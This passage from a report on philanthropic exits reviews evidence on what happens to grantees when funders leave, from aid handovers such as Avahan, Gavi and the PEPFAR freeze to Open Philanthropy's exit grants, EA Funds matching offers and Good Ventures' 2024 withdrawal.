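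How a field is doing also affects whether a foundation leaves it, which makes the effects of leaving hard to judge. MacArthur left nuclear security after an evaluation found little prospect of reaching its goals. A field in that position might have lost donors and staff anyway, so the exit may have caused only part of any later decline. Success after an exit is just as hard to interpret, because the foundation may have waited to leave until other funders arrived.

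The problem gets worse with time. Long-term effects matter most, but the longer an evaluator waits to measure them, the more other events have affected the field. Anyone who examined the nuclear field now would have to separate the effects of MacArthur's exit from those of the general difficulties of 2025. That year, 69 percent of nonprofits lost public or private funding, according to a Center for Effective Philanthropy survey cited in *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026).

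A departing foundation could make the question easier to answer by recording, before it announces the exit, what share of each grantee's income it provides. An evaluator could then check after one, three and five years whether organizations that had relied on it for 60 percent of their income did worse than those that had relied on it for 10 percent. The more dependent groups would probably also be smaller and younger, so the comparison would be imperfect, and it would miss damage that spread to every organization in the field. But it would cost little, because the foundation already has most of the figures in its grantees' annual reports.

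## What happens to grantees after a funder leaves

In a small American survey, funders and grantees answered similar questions about exits, but their answers were only recollections and opinions. Evaluators of foreign aid have gathered stronger evidence by counting how many people a programme reached before and after the donor left. But most of the programmes they studied were public services that a government could take over.

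### What funders and grantees report

In mid-2018, the Johnson Center for Philanthropy, part of Grand Valley State University in Michigan, invited 407 members of an association of foundations and nonprofits to take an online survey. Only 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits completed it. Some had no exit to report, so most results about exits come from 14 or 15 foundations and 18 nonprofits. The researchers also interviewed staff at four of the foundations and two of the nonprofits.

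| Question | Foundations | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Most common length of notice | Two to three years | One year or less |
| The grant agreement mentioned the exit | 53% | 6% |
| The foundation helped to strengthen grantees as organizations | 64% | 6% |
| The foundation had a well-developed exit plan | 100% | 39% |
| Grantees depended on the foundation | 71% | 33% |
| The foundation was open about the exit process | 47% | 72% |

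Foundations took an average of four years from deciding to leave to making their last grant, with a range of nine months to ten years. A foundation could therefore truthfully report a long exit even if it told its grantees only near the end. Both nonprofits in the interviews said they got less than three months' notice. One reported no harm. The other, smaller nonprofit had received its grant for eight or nine years and expected more. It had to change its staffing, programmes and goals and begin emergency fundraising. Its representative thought losing the grant "probably actually cost us more than we actually received".

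Nearly 80 percent of the nonprofits surveyed said the exit had harmed their organization or its work, and more than 60 percent had cut or ended programmes. Yet nearly 70 percent said they had not depended on the funder. An organization can survive losing a grant but still have to drop the programme the grant paid for. Nearly half of the nonprofits received more than ten foundation grants a year. The survey did not measure the size of the cuts, so "harm" could mean anything from cancelling a workshop to laying off half the staff.

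On one question, the nonprofits rated the foundations more favorably than the foundations rated themselves. About 72 percent of the nonprofits (13 of 18) thought the funder had been open about the exit process, compared with 47 percent of the foundations (7 of 15). Foundation staff may have rated themselves lower because they knew what they had withheld from grantees. The gap may also be due to chance, because the samples were small. If the two groups really held the same view, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six.

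### Why the two accounts differ

The widest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Nine of 14 foundations said they had helped strengthen grantees, but only one of 18 nonprofits said it had received such help. If the groups did not really differ, a gap that wide would appear in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

Even so, the foundations and the nonprofits could both be right despite the gap. The researchers could not match the nonprofits with the foundations that had left them, so the two groups may have been describing different exits. Each foundation also answered for all its grantees, while each nonprofit answered only for itself. Suppose 64 percent of foundations offer training, each to one grantee in five, and every foundation leaves the same number of grantees. Only about 13 percent of grantees would then receive any training. That is two or three organizations in a group of 18,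 so finding only one would not be surprising.

Self-selection may have widened the gaps further. The researchers suspect that nonprofits with a grievance and foundations that had thought hard about exits were more willing to take part.

Nearly 90 percent of the foundations with a formal exit plan said grantees had contributed to it, but none of the nonprofits said they had been part of any planning. The interviews support the nonprofits' account. When the researchers asked the four foundations about this, the only conversations with grantees that any of them described were those in which they broke the news. None had used grantees' comments to change the process. Four interviews are very few, but these foundations had no reason to make themselves look worse.

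Larger surveys have been done since then, but none seems to have asked about foundation exits. In February 2025 the Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American research organization, heard from 585 nonprofits about the effects of federal policy under the Trump administration, a response rate of 66 percent, according to its staff members Heidemann and Bolduc. The center's *A Sector in Crisis* (2026) updated that work. Both show that a survey of grantees can get a good response.

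Newer research suggests that foundations tend to judge themselves generously. Candid's *Do foundation leaders know what nonprofits need now* reports that over 90 percent of foundation leaders rated their own foundation as effective at understanding and responding to grantees' problems, but nonprofits rated them lower.

Nonprofits can shrink quickly when they lose money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A third of U.S. nonprofits that serve communities lost government funding* describes a survey from April to June 2025. Of the nonprofits that had suffered government cuts that year, 29 percent had already reduced their staff and 21 percent were serving fewer people. The Chronicle also reported that 87 percent of 227 foundation leaders had seen more requests for money since January. A grantee that loses a foundation grant in such a year will probably find it harder to replace than one that lost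 the same grant in 2018.

### Handing the work to someone else

Aid donors often count what they pay for, such as vaccinations or clinic visits, so they could compare the figures from before and after they leave, but few have done so. Tull (2020) explains in *Responsible exit from humanitarian interventions*, a rapid review for the British government, that budgets seldom include money for an evaluation after a programme has ended.

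Reviews of the published studies can't fill the gap. In *Exit strategies for health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, Milenova, Thusini and colleagues (2025) screened 12,837 records and found 22 suitable studies. They identified eight components of successful exits, including stable resources and local champions. But they considered only programmes that had put some kind of exit or sustainability plan into practice, and they did not collect the results. The review therefore shows what planned exits have in common, but not whether the plans worked.

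The best evidence on preparation comes from Avahan, an HIV prevention programme that the Gates Foundation started in India in 2003. It paid for about 200 local projects serving sex workers, men who have sex with men, transgender people and people who inject drugs. Between 2009 and 2013, the foundation handed the projects over to the Indian government. Mostly the same local organizations continued the work, but under government contracts and rules.

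The foundation handed over a tenth of the projects in 2009, a fifth in 2011 and the rest in 2012. *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders* (Bennett, Singh and colleagues, 2015) reports that the first round went badly. Preparation began only one to three months ahead, and some outreach workers didn't know a handover was happening. Government contracts often came months late, and projects ran short of cash and supplies.

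Projects started preparing an average of six months ahead for the second round and nine months for the third. By the third round, every project had a buffer of money and supplies to cover delays. The share of managers who said the handover had gone smoothly rose from 79 percent in 2011 to 93 percent in 2012.

The core services continued. For at least six months after the later handovers, outreach workers contacted about the same share of people as before and gave out about as many condoms per person. But 63 percent of the projects had smaller budgets, and about 30 percent ran out of condoms or medicines within a few months. Managers mostly liked the new arrangements, apart from the tighter budgets and rules. The people who used the services were less happy, because the projects had dropped general health care and concentrated on HIV testing. Losing the small sums for tea at meetings also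 hurt morale.

In *The Avahan Transition*, Ozawa, Singh and colleagues (2016) tested whether preparation predicted these results. They scored 80 projects just before the handover on 15 items, such as whether the project had adopted the government's budget rules and whether its staff knew about the plans. Scores ran from 16 to 29 out of 30. Each extra point was associated with contacting about 2.5 percentage points more of the target group each month after the handover. Better-prepared projects also did better relative to their own earlier level, so they had not simply been the strongest all along. Whether a project kept Avahan's management methods made no clear difference.

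Neither study could compare these projects with similar ones that the Gates Foundation kept funding. Well-managed organizations probably prepare well and cope well, so some of the apparent benefit of preparation may come from good management. Avahan also had an unusually willing successor funder, since the Indian government had already committed to quadrupling its HIV spending.

In *Sustaining Development*, Rogers and Coates (2015) studied 12 American food-aid projects in Bolivia, Honduras, India and Kenya, most of which also worked on health, water or farming. Two to three years after each project closed, they repeated its final survey. Good results at closing did not reliably last. In Honduras, many farmers in one charity's area were selling crops when the project ended, but far fewer were two years later. In another charity's area, fewer farmers than in the first were selling crops at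 the end, but that level held.

One reason seems to be that some charities arranged transport and buyers for the farmers until the last day. This raised incomes while the project lasted, but the farmers got no practice in arranging transport or finding buyers themselves.

No activity in the study lasted unless three things were in place before the project ended: a source of money, the skills to do the work, and a reason for people to carry on. Piped water in Bolivia and Honduras had all three, because households wanted it and paid for it, and trained local committees ran it. But the committees did not continue testing the water for germs, because the charities had always arranged the tests and households saw no need to treat water that looked clean. In Kenya, unpaid health workers spent far less time with families after the food rations and supplies ended. Kenyan savings groups kept going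 and expanded. They had lent only their members' own money, and most had been running themselves long before the charity left.

Rogers and Coates formed their idea of what makes work last after their first round of interviews and then tested it on the same 12 projects, which is a weak test. A severe drought also affected the results in Kenya. Their warning about good results at closing is better supported, because it relies only on the figures from the two surveys.

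### Comparison with countries that kept their support

Gavi, an international alliance, helps poorer countries pay for vaccines. As a country's income rises, it pays a growing share of the cost until Gavi withdraws. Researchers have tried to estimate what would have happened if Gavi had kept funding the countries it left.

Kolesar, Spruk and Tsheten (2023), in *Evaluating Country Performance After Transitioning From Gavi Assistance*, studied eight countries that had left Gavi support by 2017. They compared each with a "synthetic control", an average of countries that still received support, weighted to match the real country as closely as possible before its exit. If the country's vaccination rate later falls below that average, the gap is an estimate of how much leaving Gavi support lowered the rate.

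Most of the eight countries did at least as well as their controls. The clear exceptions were Bosnia and Herzegovina and Ukraine. In Bosnia, the share of one-year-olds with a measles vaccination fell from 90 percent in the last year of support to 68 percent in 2020, about 25 percentage points below the control. Ukraine's rate dropped steeply and then recovered, but in 2020 it was still about 12 points below its control. Vaccination in both countries had been unstable or falling before Gavi left, which could have served as a warning. Exits went better in countries with stable politics and effective administrations, although eight cases are too few to test this properly.

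A synthetic control can't separate the effect of the exit from the effects of other events in the same country. Ukraine's decline began in 2007, a year before its exit, during a political crisis and amid rumours about unsafe vaccines. The comparison countries also tend to be poorer, since countries leave Gavi when their incomes rise, and no mixture of them closely resembles China, one of the eight. The results for Turkmenistan are inconsistent, because the paper reports both unusually high coverage and a significant fall for the same vaccine. The study is good evidence that a gradual exit need not damage a service the government wants to keep, but weaker evidence about why some exits fail.

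### When the money stops overnight

These exits were all planned, but on 24 January 2025 the American government abruptly ordered work under its foreign aid grants to stop. The order covered PEPFAR, the government's HIV programme, which was helping to treat about 20 million people. A waiver soon allowed treatment and some other services to resume.

Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, analysed reports from 31,628 clinics and community sites. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of people on treatment fell by only 1.3 percent. Other services suffered much more:

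- HIV tests fell by 18 percent over the year.
- The number of people starting medicine to prevent infection fell by 33 percent.
- The programme lost more than 62,000 health workers who dealt directly with patients, or 24 percent.

Soon after the freeze, 86 percent of the organizations running PEPFAR's services expected patients to lose access to treatment within a month. The waiver probably prevented much of this, and many governments reassigned staff to keep services open. Predictions made in the first weeks after losing a funder are therefore a poor substitute for later counts of what happened. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* cites modelling studies that estimate more than 120,000 deaths from the disruption by November 2025, but that figure also rests on assumptions rather than a count.

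The small fall in treatment may still give too hopeful a picture, because people have to be tested before they can be treated. The number starting treatment fell by 24 percent. Community sites, which mostly do outreach, carried out 42 percent fewer tests, compared with 6 percent fewer at the clinics that reported in every quarter.

Missing reports make the damage hard to measure. PEPFAR's data do not distinguish between a clinic that treated nobody and one that didn't report. The reported number of people on treatment dropped from 19.0 million to 15.5 million in early 2025, then rose to 20.1 million by September, largely because many clinics stopped reporting and then started again. Sites that had treated about 440,000 people disappeared from the data, which can't show how many of those patients found care elsewhere.

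Surveys of former grantees also miss those that have closed, unless researchers contact grantees as soon as the money stops and again later. *Consequences of United States funding suspensions on community‐led HIV services* reports the first step, a survey answered by 40 organizations in Latin America and the Caribbean within two months of the US funding freeze. Of the 24 that had received American money in the past year, 21 reported a freeze or suspension. A second survey of the same organizations would be needed to show how many survived.

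Leaving in a hurry can also be expensive for the funder. Tull describes how EveryChild, a British charity, tried to close its 15-year-old office in Peru within three months because it was short of money. The closure took longer than that and cost extra in legal fees and staff time.

### Groups with no government to take over

A research or advocacy group can seldom expect a government to take over its funding as India did with Avahan. Governments pay for plenty of research, but few want to pay for criticism of their own policies. Charging fees, which kept the water running in Bolivia, is not much easier. A policy institute can sell training or advice, but its clients may not need the work the foundation supported.

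The parts of the aid programmes that most resembled advocacy did badly. In Avahan, community organizing suffered most from the handover because the government had less interest and experience in it. The Gates Foundation had to provide three more years of limited support. At PEPFAR's sites, community outreach shrank far more than care in clinics. A foundation that leaves advocacy groups should therefore expect worse results than the averages for aid programmes suggest, unless other donors are ready to step in.

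Some of the lessons don't depend on a government. The Kenyan savings groups did well partly because they were already running themselves before the exit. A research group likewise needs early practice in raising funds, organizing its own conferences and dealing with its own lawyers, while the grant can still cover the cost of mistakes.

A foundation could also easily adapt Avahan's readiness score by checking whether each grantee has other funders, how many months its reserves would last, whether its staff know about the exit and whether it has applied for new grants. These items differ from Avahan's, so nobody knows yet how well such a score would predict whether grantees survive. But it would at least show which groups need help before the money runs out.

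Handing over projects in rounds is harder to copy. It let the Gates Foundation learn from a bad first attempt that involved only a tenth of the projects. A foundation with thirty grantees could similarly leave three first and improve the process for the rest. Those three would suffer from the foundation's mistakes, although they would also be the first to approach other donors.

Measuring the results would take care, because research groups have no equivalent of a monthly count of condoms. Publications are misleading in the short run, since a paper that appears a year after the exit may describe work the old grant paid for. Staff numbers, income from other funders and the survival of the main projects would show trouble sooner. An evaluator could compare these figures between groups that lost their funding and similar groups that kept it. The comparison would be fairest after an exit unrelated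 to performance, such as when a donor loses interest in a whole subject and stops funding strong and weak groups alike.

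## Open Philanthropy's exit grants and matching offers

Open Philanthropy's founders learned about exits as grantees, at GiveWell, before they made any themselves. In 2008, when GiveWell was little known and unsure whether it could raise enough money to continue, the Hewlett Foundation gave it $100,000. This was GiveWell's first grant from a foundation, and Hewlett gave about the same amount in most later years. The money came from Hewlett's Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative, which spent $12 million over eight years to give donors better information about charities. In November 2013 Hewlett decided to end the initiative because it did not expect to reach its goal of influencing 10 percent of individual giving in the United States.

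Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy, praised Hewlett's exit in GiveWell's *Thoughts on the end of Hewlett's Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative* (2014). Hewlett told GiveWell well before the public announcement, answered its questions and renewed its two-year grant as an "exit grant". Karnofsky thought the 10 percent goal had been unrealistic and disagreed with Hewlett's reasons for stopping, but applauded the foundation for publishing them. The Hewlett Foundation's *GiveWell* page lists the final grant as $200,000 in general operating support over 24 months, dated 17 November 2014. GiveWell could therefore count on Hewlett's money for about three years after the decision.

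This exit was easy to handle well because Hewlett supplied less than 7 percent of GiveWell's revenue, which GiveWell expected to exceed $1.5 million a year by then. Most AI safety groups that Open Philanthropy has left probably depended on it for a larger share of their revenue.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a general exit policy like GiveWell's aim of providing two years of funding from the decision to leave. The closest it has come to stating a standard is an apology from its head, Alexander Berger, when Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in 2024. He apologized to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise" and for not anticipating it better. Otherwise, its practice has to be inferred from individual grants.

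### The exit grants

Open Philanthropy's clearest explanation for an exit grant comes from outside AI safety. In 2016 it recommended a two-year grant of $300,000 to Future of Research, a group that wants to improve how science works. It later added a $150,000 exit grant, enough for another year at the same rate, to support the group while it looked for other funding. Open Philanthropy explained that it had spent less time on science policy than it had expected and was not in a position to evaluate the group's work. Future of Research could show this explanation to other foundations as evidence that its performance was not the reason Open Philanthropy stopped funding it.

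Open Philanthropy also made a smaller grant, of $100,000, to Precision Development because GiveWell was abolishing the "standout charity" label that the charity had held. GiveWell had recommended the grant (*Precision Development — Exit Grant*).

Open Philanthropy has also described at least three grants to AI safety groups, or parts of them, as exit grants.

| Recipient | Date | Exit grant | Period | Purpose |
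|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | About one year | General support |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | October 2023 | $370,000 | Part of a two-year package | Work other than LessWrong and new projects |
| Foundation for American Innovation | July 2024 | $423,500 | Not stated | AI safety policy work, including operating costs |

The Center for AI Safety works on research, advocacy and field-building. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, the final grant followed earlier support in April 2023. The center could spend the final grant as it liked. Open Philanthropy did not publish when it told the center that its funding would end. If the news came with the grant, the center had about a year to replace the money, half the time GiveWell normally provides.

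Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* describes a final $423,500 grant to the foundation, a right-leaning think tank in Washington. It mentions previous support in June 2023 but not how long the final grant should last. The donors may have made the decision to exit. In a comment linked from Aceso Under Glass' podcast episode about Open Philanthropy, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's AI governance work, discusses Good Ventures not funding right-of-centre work.

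Open Philanthropy gave no reason on the grant page for either exit, and did not mention introductions to other funders or plans to check on the grantees later. It may have done all of this privately. But other foundations reading the public record can't tell whether it had doubts about the work or expected others to pay for it. Adding two sentences like those it wrote about Future of Research would have had no downside, unless it did not want to publish the true reason.

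### Lightcone's other work

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers publish and argue, and has built an event venue called Lighthaven. In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million over two years in general support, which helped pay for the forum and shared offices. In October 2023 it recommended another $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else, according to Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)*.

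This was a partial exit. Average yearly support fell by about a third, from $2.25 million to $1.48 million. If each set of grants began when Good Ventures awarded it, the two sets overlapped for most of a year, and Lightcone would have felt the drop only in late 2024. The exit grant alone equalled about two months of support at the 2022 rate. It is unclear whether that was stingy, because neither side has published what the other work cost.

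Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, described the decision in 2024, in comments under an Open Philanthropy post about Good Ventures' withdrawal. He had applied for funding about 14 months earlier. By his account, after six months of delays, the staff told him "out of the blue" that they were interested in funding only LessWrong, while he was still expecting to tell them more about Lightcone's plans. He said they never asked how much money the other projects needed.

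On this account, Lightcone got its notice and its final grant at about the same time. The delay made things worse, because for half a year Habryka had reason to plan for approval. An early answer would have given Lightcone six more months to find another funder. Habryka had a grievance and was recalling events from the year before, but a request in spring 2023 and a six-month wait are consistent with the October grants.

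The other work included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a newer programme, Lightspeed Grants, both of which distributed money from Jaan Tallinn. The launch announcement for Lightspeed Grants complained that applicants could wait months for an answer and that donors often held back to see whether someone else would pay first. Habryka hoped the programme would attract funders besides Tallinn, and had asked Open Philanthropy to pay for software development and staff, not for the grants themselves. Lightcone largely stopped work on Lightspeed Grants after the cut.

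Another participant in the discussion argued that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for a system that gave away his money. Habryka agreed that this was "not a crazy decision", but gave more weight to earlier years, when Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them had discouraged such work by giving the impression that it was a waste of time. The participant's argument is reasonable for running costs, but a system that many donors can use benefits grantees across the field, and Tallinn had no particular reason to pay for the part meant for others.

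Dustin Moskovitz replied to Habryka that he was sorry to hear Open Philanthropy might have discouraged attempts to diversify funding, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time and energy lost. The reply reads as if Moskovitz hadn't known about this, which suggests that the staff made the decision. Habryka later put more of the blame on the donors, claiming in the podcast that Moskovitz became more concerned about reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024, and that staff then avoided anything that was not obviously safe because they had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If the change came in mid-2023, it could have affected Lightcone's application. Aceso Under Glass calls the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

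Neither Habryka's comments nor the grant record mentions introductions to other funders. In November 2024, after Good Ventures had also announced its withdrawal, Lightcone Infrastructure appealed to the public for about $3 million to cover the next 12 months. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, it blamed "a shifting funding landscape". According to *Oliver Habryka interview good discourse needs leadership*, Habryka has since launched a project to reform grantmaking that handles $35 million a quarter.

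### Two-to-one matching for EA Funds

While Lightcone waited for an answer, Open Philanthropy was trying to make two other grantmakers less dependent on it. Both were part of EA Funds, which collects donations and regrants them to projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for AI safety research and work on other global risks. The Infrastructure Fund supports groups, courses and research within the movement.

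Open Philanthropy had unusually close ties to both funds. In 2022–23 it supplied a substantial part of the money they gave away and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. Their chairs, Asya Bergal and Max Daniel, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, who supervised them there, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds.

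Parikh, posting as calebp (2023), announced the separation in *EA Funds organisational update* on 2 August 2023. Daniel would step down as chair that day and Bergal in October. Open Philanthropy would stop giving fixed grants and instead, for six months, give two dollars for every dollar that others gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

The publicly stated reason was that, after the FTX Future Fund collapsed, both sides wanted a grantmaker visibly independent of Open Philanthropy, so that small projects would rely less on one funder and people would feel freer to disagree with it. Zabel added a candid caveat, which may not have helped fundraisers, that the match was "not necessarily" a strong endorsement of the funds, although Open Philanthropy thought their processes reasonable and had often valued the projects they found.

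Zabel also said that any unmatched money would probably go to other grants in Open Philanthropy's portfolio for the long-term future. A donor who gave $1,000 therefore moved another $2,000 to the chosen fund, probably from other work in the same broad area. The match was worth most to people who thought the fund would choose grants better than Open Philanthropy would.

#### Whether the match could close the gap

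The announcement estimated how much each fund could spend before further grants would fall below its standard. The first four rows of the table give the estimates for the six months, and the last row shows what happened.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Could usefully spend | $6 million | $4.8 million |
| Donations expected without a special appeal | $720,000 | $402,000 |
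| Match on those donations | $1.44 million | $804,000 |
| Remaining shortfall | $3.84 million | About $3.6 million |
| Match actually earned | $3.5 million | About $2 million |

Parikh estimated that another $1.27 million in donations would close the Long-Term Future Fund's gap, since Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for each one donated. But that would have brought total donations to about $2 million, which called for a $4 million match, and Open Philanthropy had capped its match at $3.5 million. The fund therefore needed nearly $1.8 million more in donations.

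Even so, it had used up the whole match by 21 December 2023, according to a later comment by calebp under the announcement, so eligible donors had given at least $1.75 million in less than five months. The match brought that to $5.25 million, close to the $6 million target. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that individual donors gave the Infrastructure Fund about $1.2 million between the end of August 2023 and the spring of 2024, of which Open Philanthropy matched about $1 million.

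Both funds collected more than twice the donations they had expected. The match probably helped, but EA Funds was also fundraising and the period included December, when people give most. Some donors may have brought forward gifts they would have made later in 2024.

Open Philanthropy would not match donations from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total or seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel thought that including such donors could make the funds more dependent on the field's existing major donors. Yet those donors were the most likely to replace a large part of Open Philanthropy's money, and six months left little time to persuade a new foundation to give. The offer also had no fixed minimum payment, so a failed appeal would have left both funds with very little. Open Philanthropy said it might match donations again afterwards,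 perhaps at a lower rate, but did not commit to doing so.

EA Funds had spent about $700,000 on operating costs in the previous year, and when someone asked who would now pay them, Parikh did not yet know. Open Philanthropy later recommended two grants totalling $5,026,513 to EA Funds, partly for operating costs and partly for both funds to regrant. The total is close to the roughly $5.5 million that the two matches would have cost, so Open Philanthropy may have paid much of the match through these grants.

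#### How independent the funds became

Zhang and colleagues confirm that Open Philanthropy employees left the Infrastructure Fund's leadership posts as planned and that the fund expected to rely more on individual donors. Open Philanthropy staff could still serve as ordinary fund managers. Replacing the chairs was difficult, as Parikh had predicted, and Parikh was still the Infrastructure Fund's interim chair in spring 2024.

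The Infrastructure Fund became financially independent by keeping its grantmaking small. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *EAIF isn’t currently funding constrained* (2024) reports that in November 2024 the fund had $3.3 million available and no significant need for more. But it expected to grant only $1.4 million that year, compared with around $10 million in 2022, according to Parikh. At the 2024 pace, its reserves would last more than two years.

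A shortage of donations can't fully explain the smaller grants, since the fund had unspent money. It was also changing its strategy to focus on research into priorities and on the movement's general principles, and had few experienced staff. Applicants used to the old budget lost out whatever the cause. A funder that wants a grantmaking body to survive its exit should therefore look at both the body's bank balance and how much it gives away afterwards. The Long-Term Future Fund, which raised more, has since closed and passed its remaining money to new programmes.

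### Just Impact

Open Philanthropy's most generous exit was from criminal justice reform in the United States. Over six years, the programme had made hundreds of grants worth more than $130 million. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy turned it into an independent organization, Just Impact, led by Chloe Cockburn and Jesse Rothman, who had been running the programme. In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Robinson and Berger (2021) announced about $50 million in seed money over three and a half years. Open Philanthropy's grant record, updated in May 2024, lists $52 million.

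The old programme had spent an average of about $22 million a year, and the seed money came to about $15 million a year. This funding for the field therefore fell by roughly a third, and its future was uncertain from about May 2025. Individual grantees got no promise of funding, but they could apply to people who already knew their work.

Robinson and Berger gave a reason that any grantee could repeat. Open Philanthropy had concluded that the best charities working in poor countries, such as those distributing bednets against malaria, did more good per dollar than programmes for citizens of rich countries. It also said that the criminal justice team had done impressive work and attracted other major donors. Donors who care mainly about cost-effectiveness might still have reached the same conclusion and given to global health instead. The announcement was aimed at donors who had already decided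 to give to criminal justice, and it recommended Just Impact to them as a "strong bet".

This was also the only case with an announced plan for follow-up. Open Philanthropy said it would track Just Impact's progress, keep reconsidering how much support to give and perhaps continue funding it after the seed grant. It called the spin-out an experiment and hoped to learn whether it should regularly launch programmes and then make them independent.

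Just Impact is still hard to judge by its fundraising. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research organization, reports that the Just Impact Fund has advised on more than $250 million in grants. This total is nearly five times the seed money, but it may include grants that Cockburn's team recommended while still at Open Philanthropy.

No AI safety group in the table above got a comparable exit. This is partly because a whole programme is much larger than a single grantee, and because criminal justice had other wealthy funders who might join. But the staff could also plan a long exit when they had time, and they had discussed a different structure for more than a year before the announcement.

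### University groups

In 2024 and 2025, other organizations took over Open Philanthropy's small grants for student groups, which introduce students to effective altruism or AI safety through talks, reading courses and retreats. Open Philanthropy (2024) announced that it would stop taking applications from effective altruism groups after 31 December 2024. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had run such a programme until 2022 and still trained and mentored the organizers, would take over. Open Philanthropy explained that small grants took a lot of effort to do well and that the centre knew the groups better. It stressed that Good Ventures had not made the decision and that it still thought student groups were very valuable.

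On the same date, it stopped accepting new stipend applications from undergraduate organizers, including those of AI safety groups, although it would still pay for food, events and retreats. Nobody was taking over the stipends, so this was a true exit. Open Philanthropy called the decision difficult. It had found in surveys that the pay moderately increased organizers' motivation, effectiveness and hours, but that other students often viewed it unfavourably. Organizers who applied before the deadline could generally expect money until the end of the academic year, so many had several months' notice.

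One reader objected that unpaid posts would favour students from well-off families and suggested stipends for those in financial need. Habryka objected that spending less effectively to look frugal was a waste of money and a bad example for clubs that teach cost-effectiveness. Another reader replied to him that a group's reputation on campus affects how many students join, so a funder has to include it when judging cost-effectiveness. The objection about well-off students is harder to answer than Habryka's, because Open Philanthropy could have kept a smaller programme based on need.

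Open Philanthropy also mistakenly announced an end to stipends for all student organizers. It had meant to keep paying graduate students in groups outside effective altruism, but it corrected the announcement only on 21 January 2025, three weeks after the deadline. By then some graduate organizers may have given up on applying.

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its programme on the day it announced the change and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, an organization that helps people enter AI safety. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) presented the replacement, which combined funding with the mentoring Kairos already offered. Open Philanthropy again gave a reason that did not reflect badly on the grantees: Kairos had a good record with student groups and could support them more actively.

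Open Philanthropy gave no public notice period, but this mattered little for most groups because a successor funder, Kairos, was ready the same day. It mattered more for graduate organizers and for the groups that Kairos did not take on. Kairos had not fully settled how to pay graduate organizers and thought another nonprofit might hire them, while the remaining groups needed a separate arrangement. If Open Philanthropy had kept accepting applications for a few weeks after Kairos started, both would have had time to sort this out.

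Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed a call for proposals on AI governance on 25 January 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals*. A funder may close a call because it has enough applications or plans another round, so a closed call is not necessarily an exit. An organization whose grant is about to run out needs to know which it is to decide whether to wait or start looking for other money.

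## Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal and its partial reversal

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", or subjects within its larger focus areas. It said these accounted for less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme, and it generally planned to give more in the areas it kept, but by default it would not enter new areas in the near term. It had already told the grantees immediately affected. It apologized to them and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

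Good Ventures said it withdrew because its leaders had too little attention to spare. It had added many subjects over the previous couple of years as it tried to spend faster, and each one took up their time and energy. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. It also admitted that it was very likely giving up good opportunities, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

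Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, shared the news on the effective altruism movement's online forum on 14 June. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologized to grantees for the surprise and called reliance on a single funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes. He also said staff would now need a stronger case for any grant likely to demand much of Good Ventures' attention, so groups outside the areas Good Ventures was leaving could lose money too. Dustin Moskovitz joined the long discussion that followed. He has since deleted his account and the forum shows his comments as anonymous, but the replies usually make clear which ones are his.

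### The unpublished list

Neither organization published a list of the abandoned subjects. One participant in the discussion knew of four: wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Berger had named only digital minds, which he described as an area his staff had hoped to explore, so part of the announcement concerned work that Good Ventures would never start.

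Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, described another exclusion in a passage that Pollock quotes in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*. Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for organizations doing almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work. The rationality community is a network of people, many of them LessWrong readers, who try to reason more accurately and took an early interest in AI risk. Habryka found the exclusion's exact limits "confusing and unclear".

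This exclusion is less clear-cut than the one for shrimp welfare, because a charity knows whether it works on shrimp, but an AI safety group that holds events with rationalists cannot easily tell whether it is excluded. Habryka called the policy a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz replied that he could not know every grantee and that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". When Habryka reported that people at Open Philanthropy had become afraid to propose certain things, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect, said he had not intended it and promised to try to reduce it.

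Good Ventures could have listed the subjects it was leaving without naming grantees. There can be good reasons not to name them. The Navigation Fund, a foundation that later replaced some of the money, did not publish a list of grantees either, and Wild Animal Initiative, one of the charities it helped, understood that at least one of the others feared bad publicity. Several people in the discussion asked for a list of subjects, including small donors who wanted to know where money was now short. Another donor asked which grants the staff would have recommended if the policy had not changed, and offered to consider funding them. Answering these requests would have been a form of transition support that took little effort.

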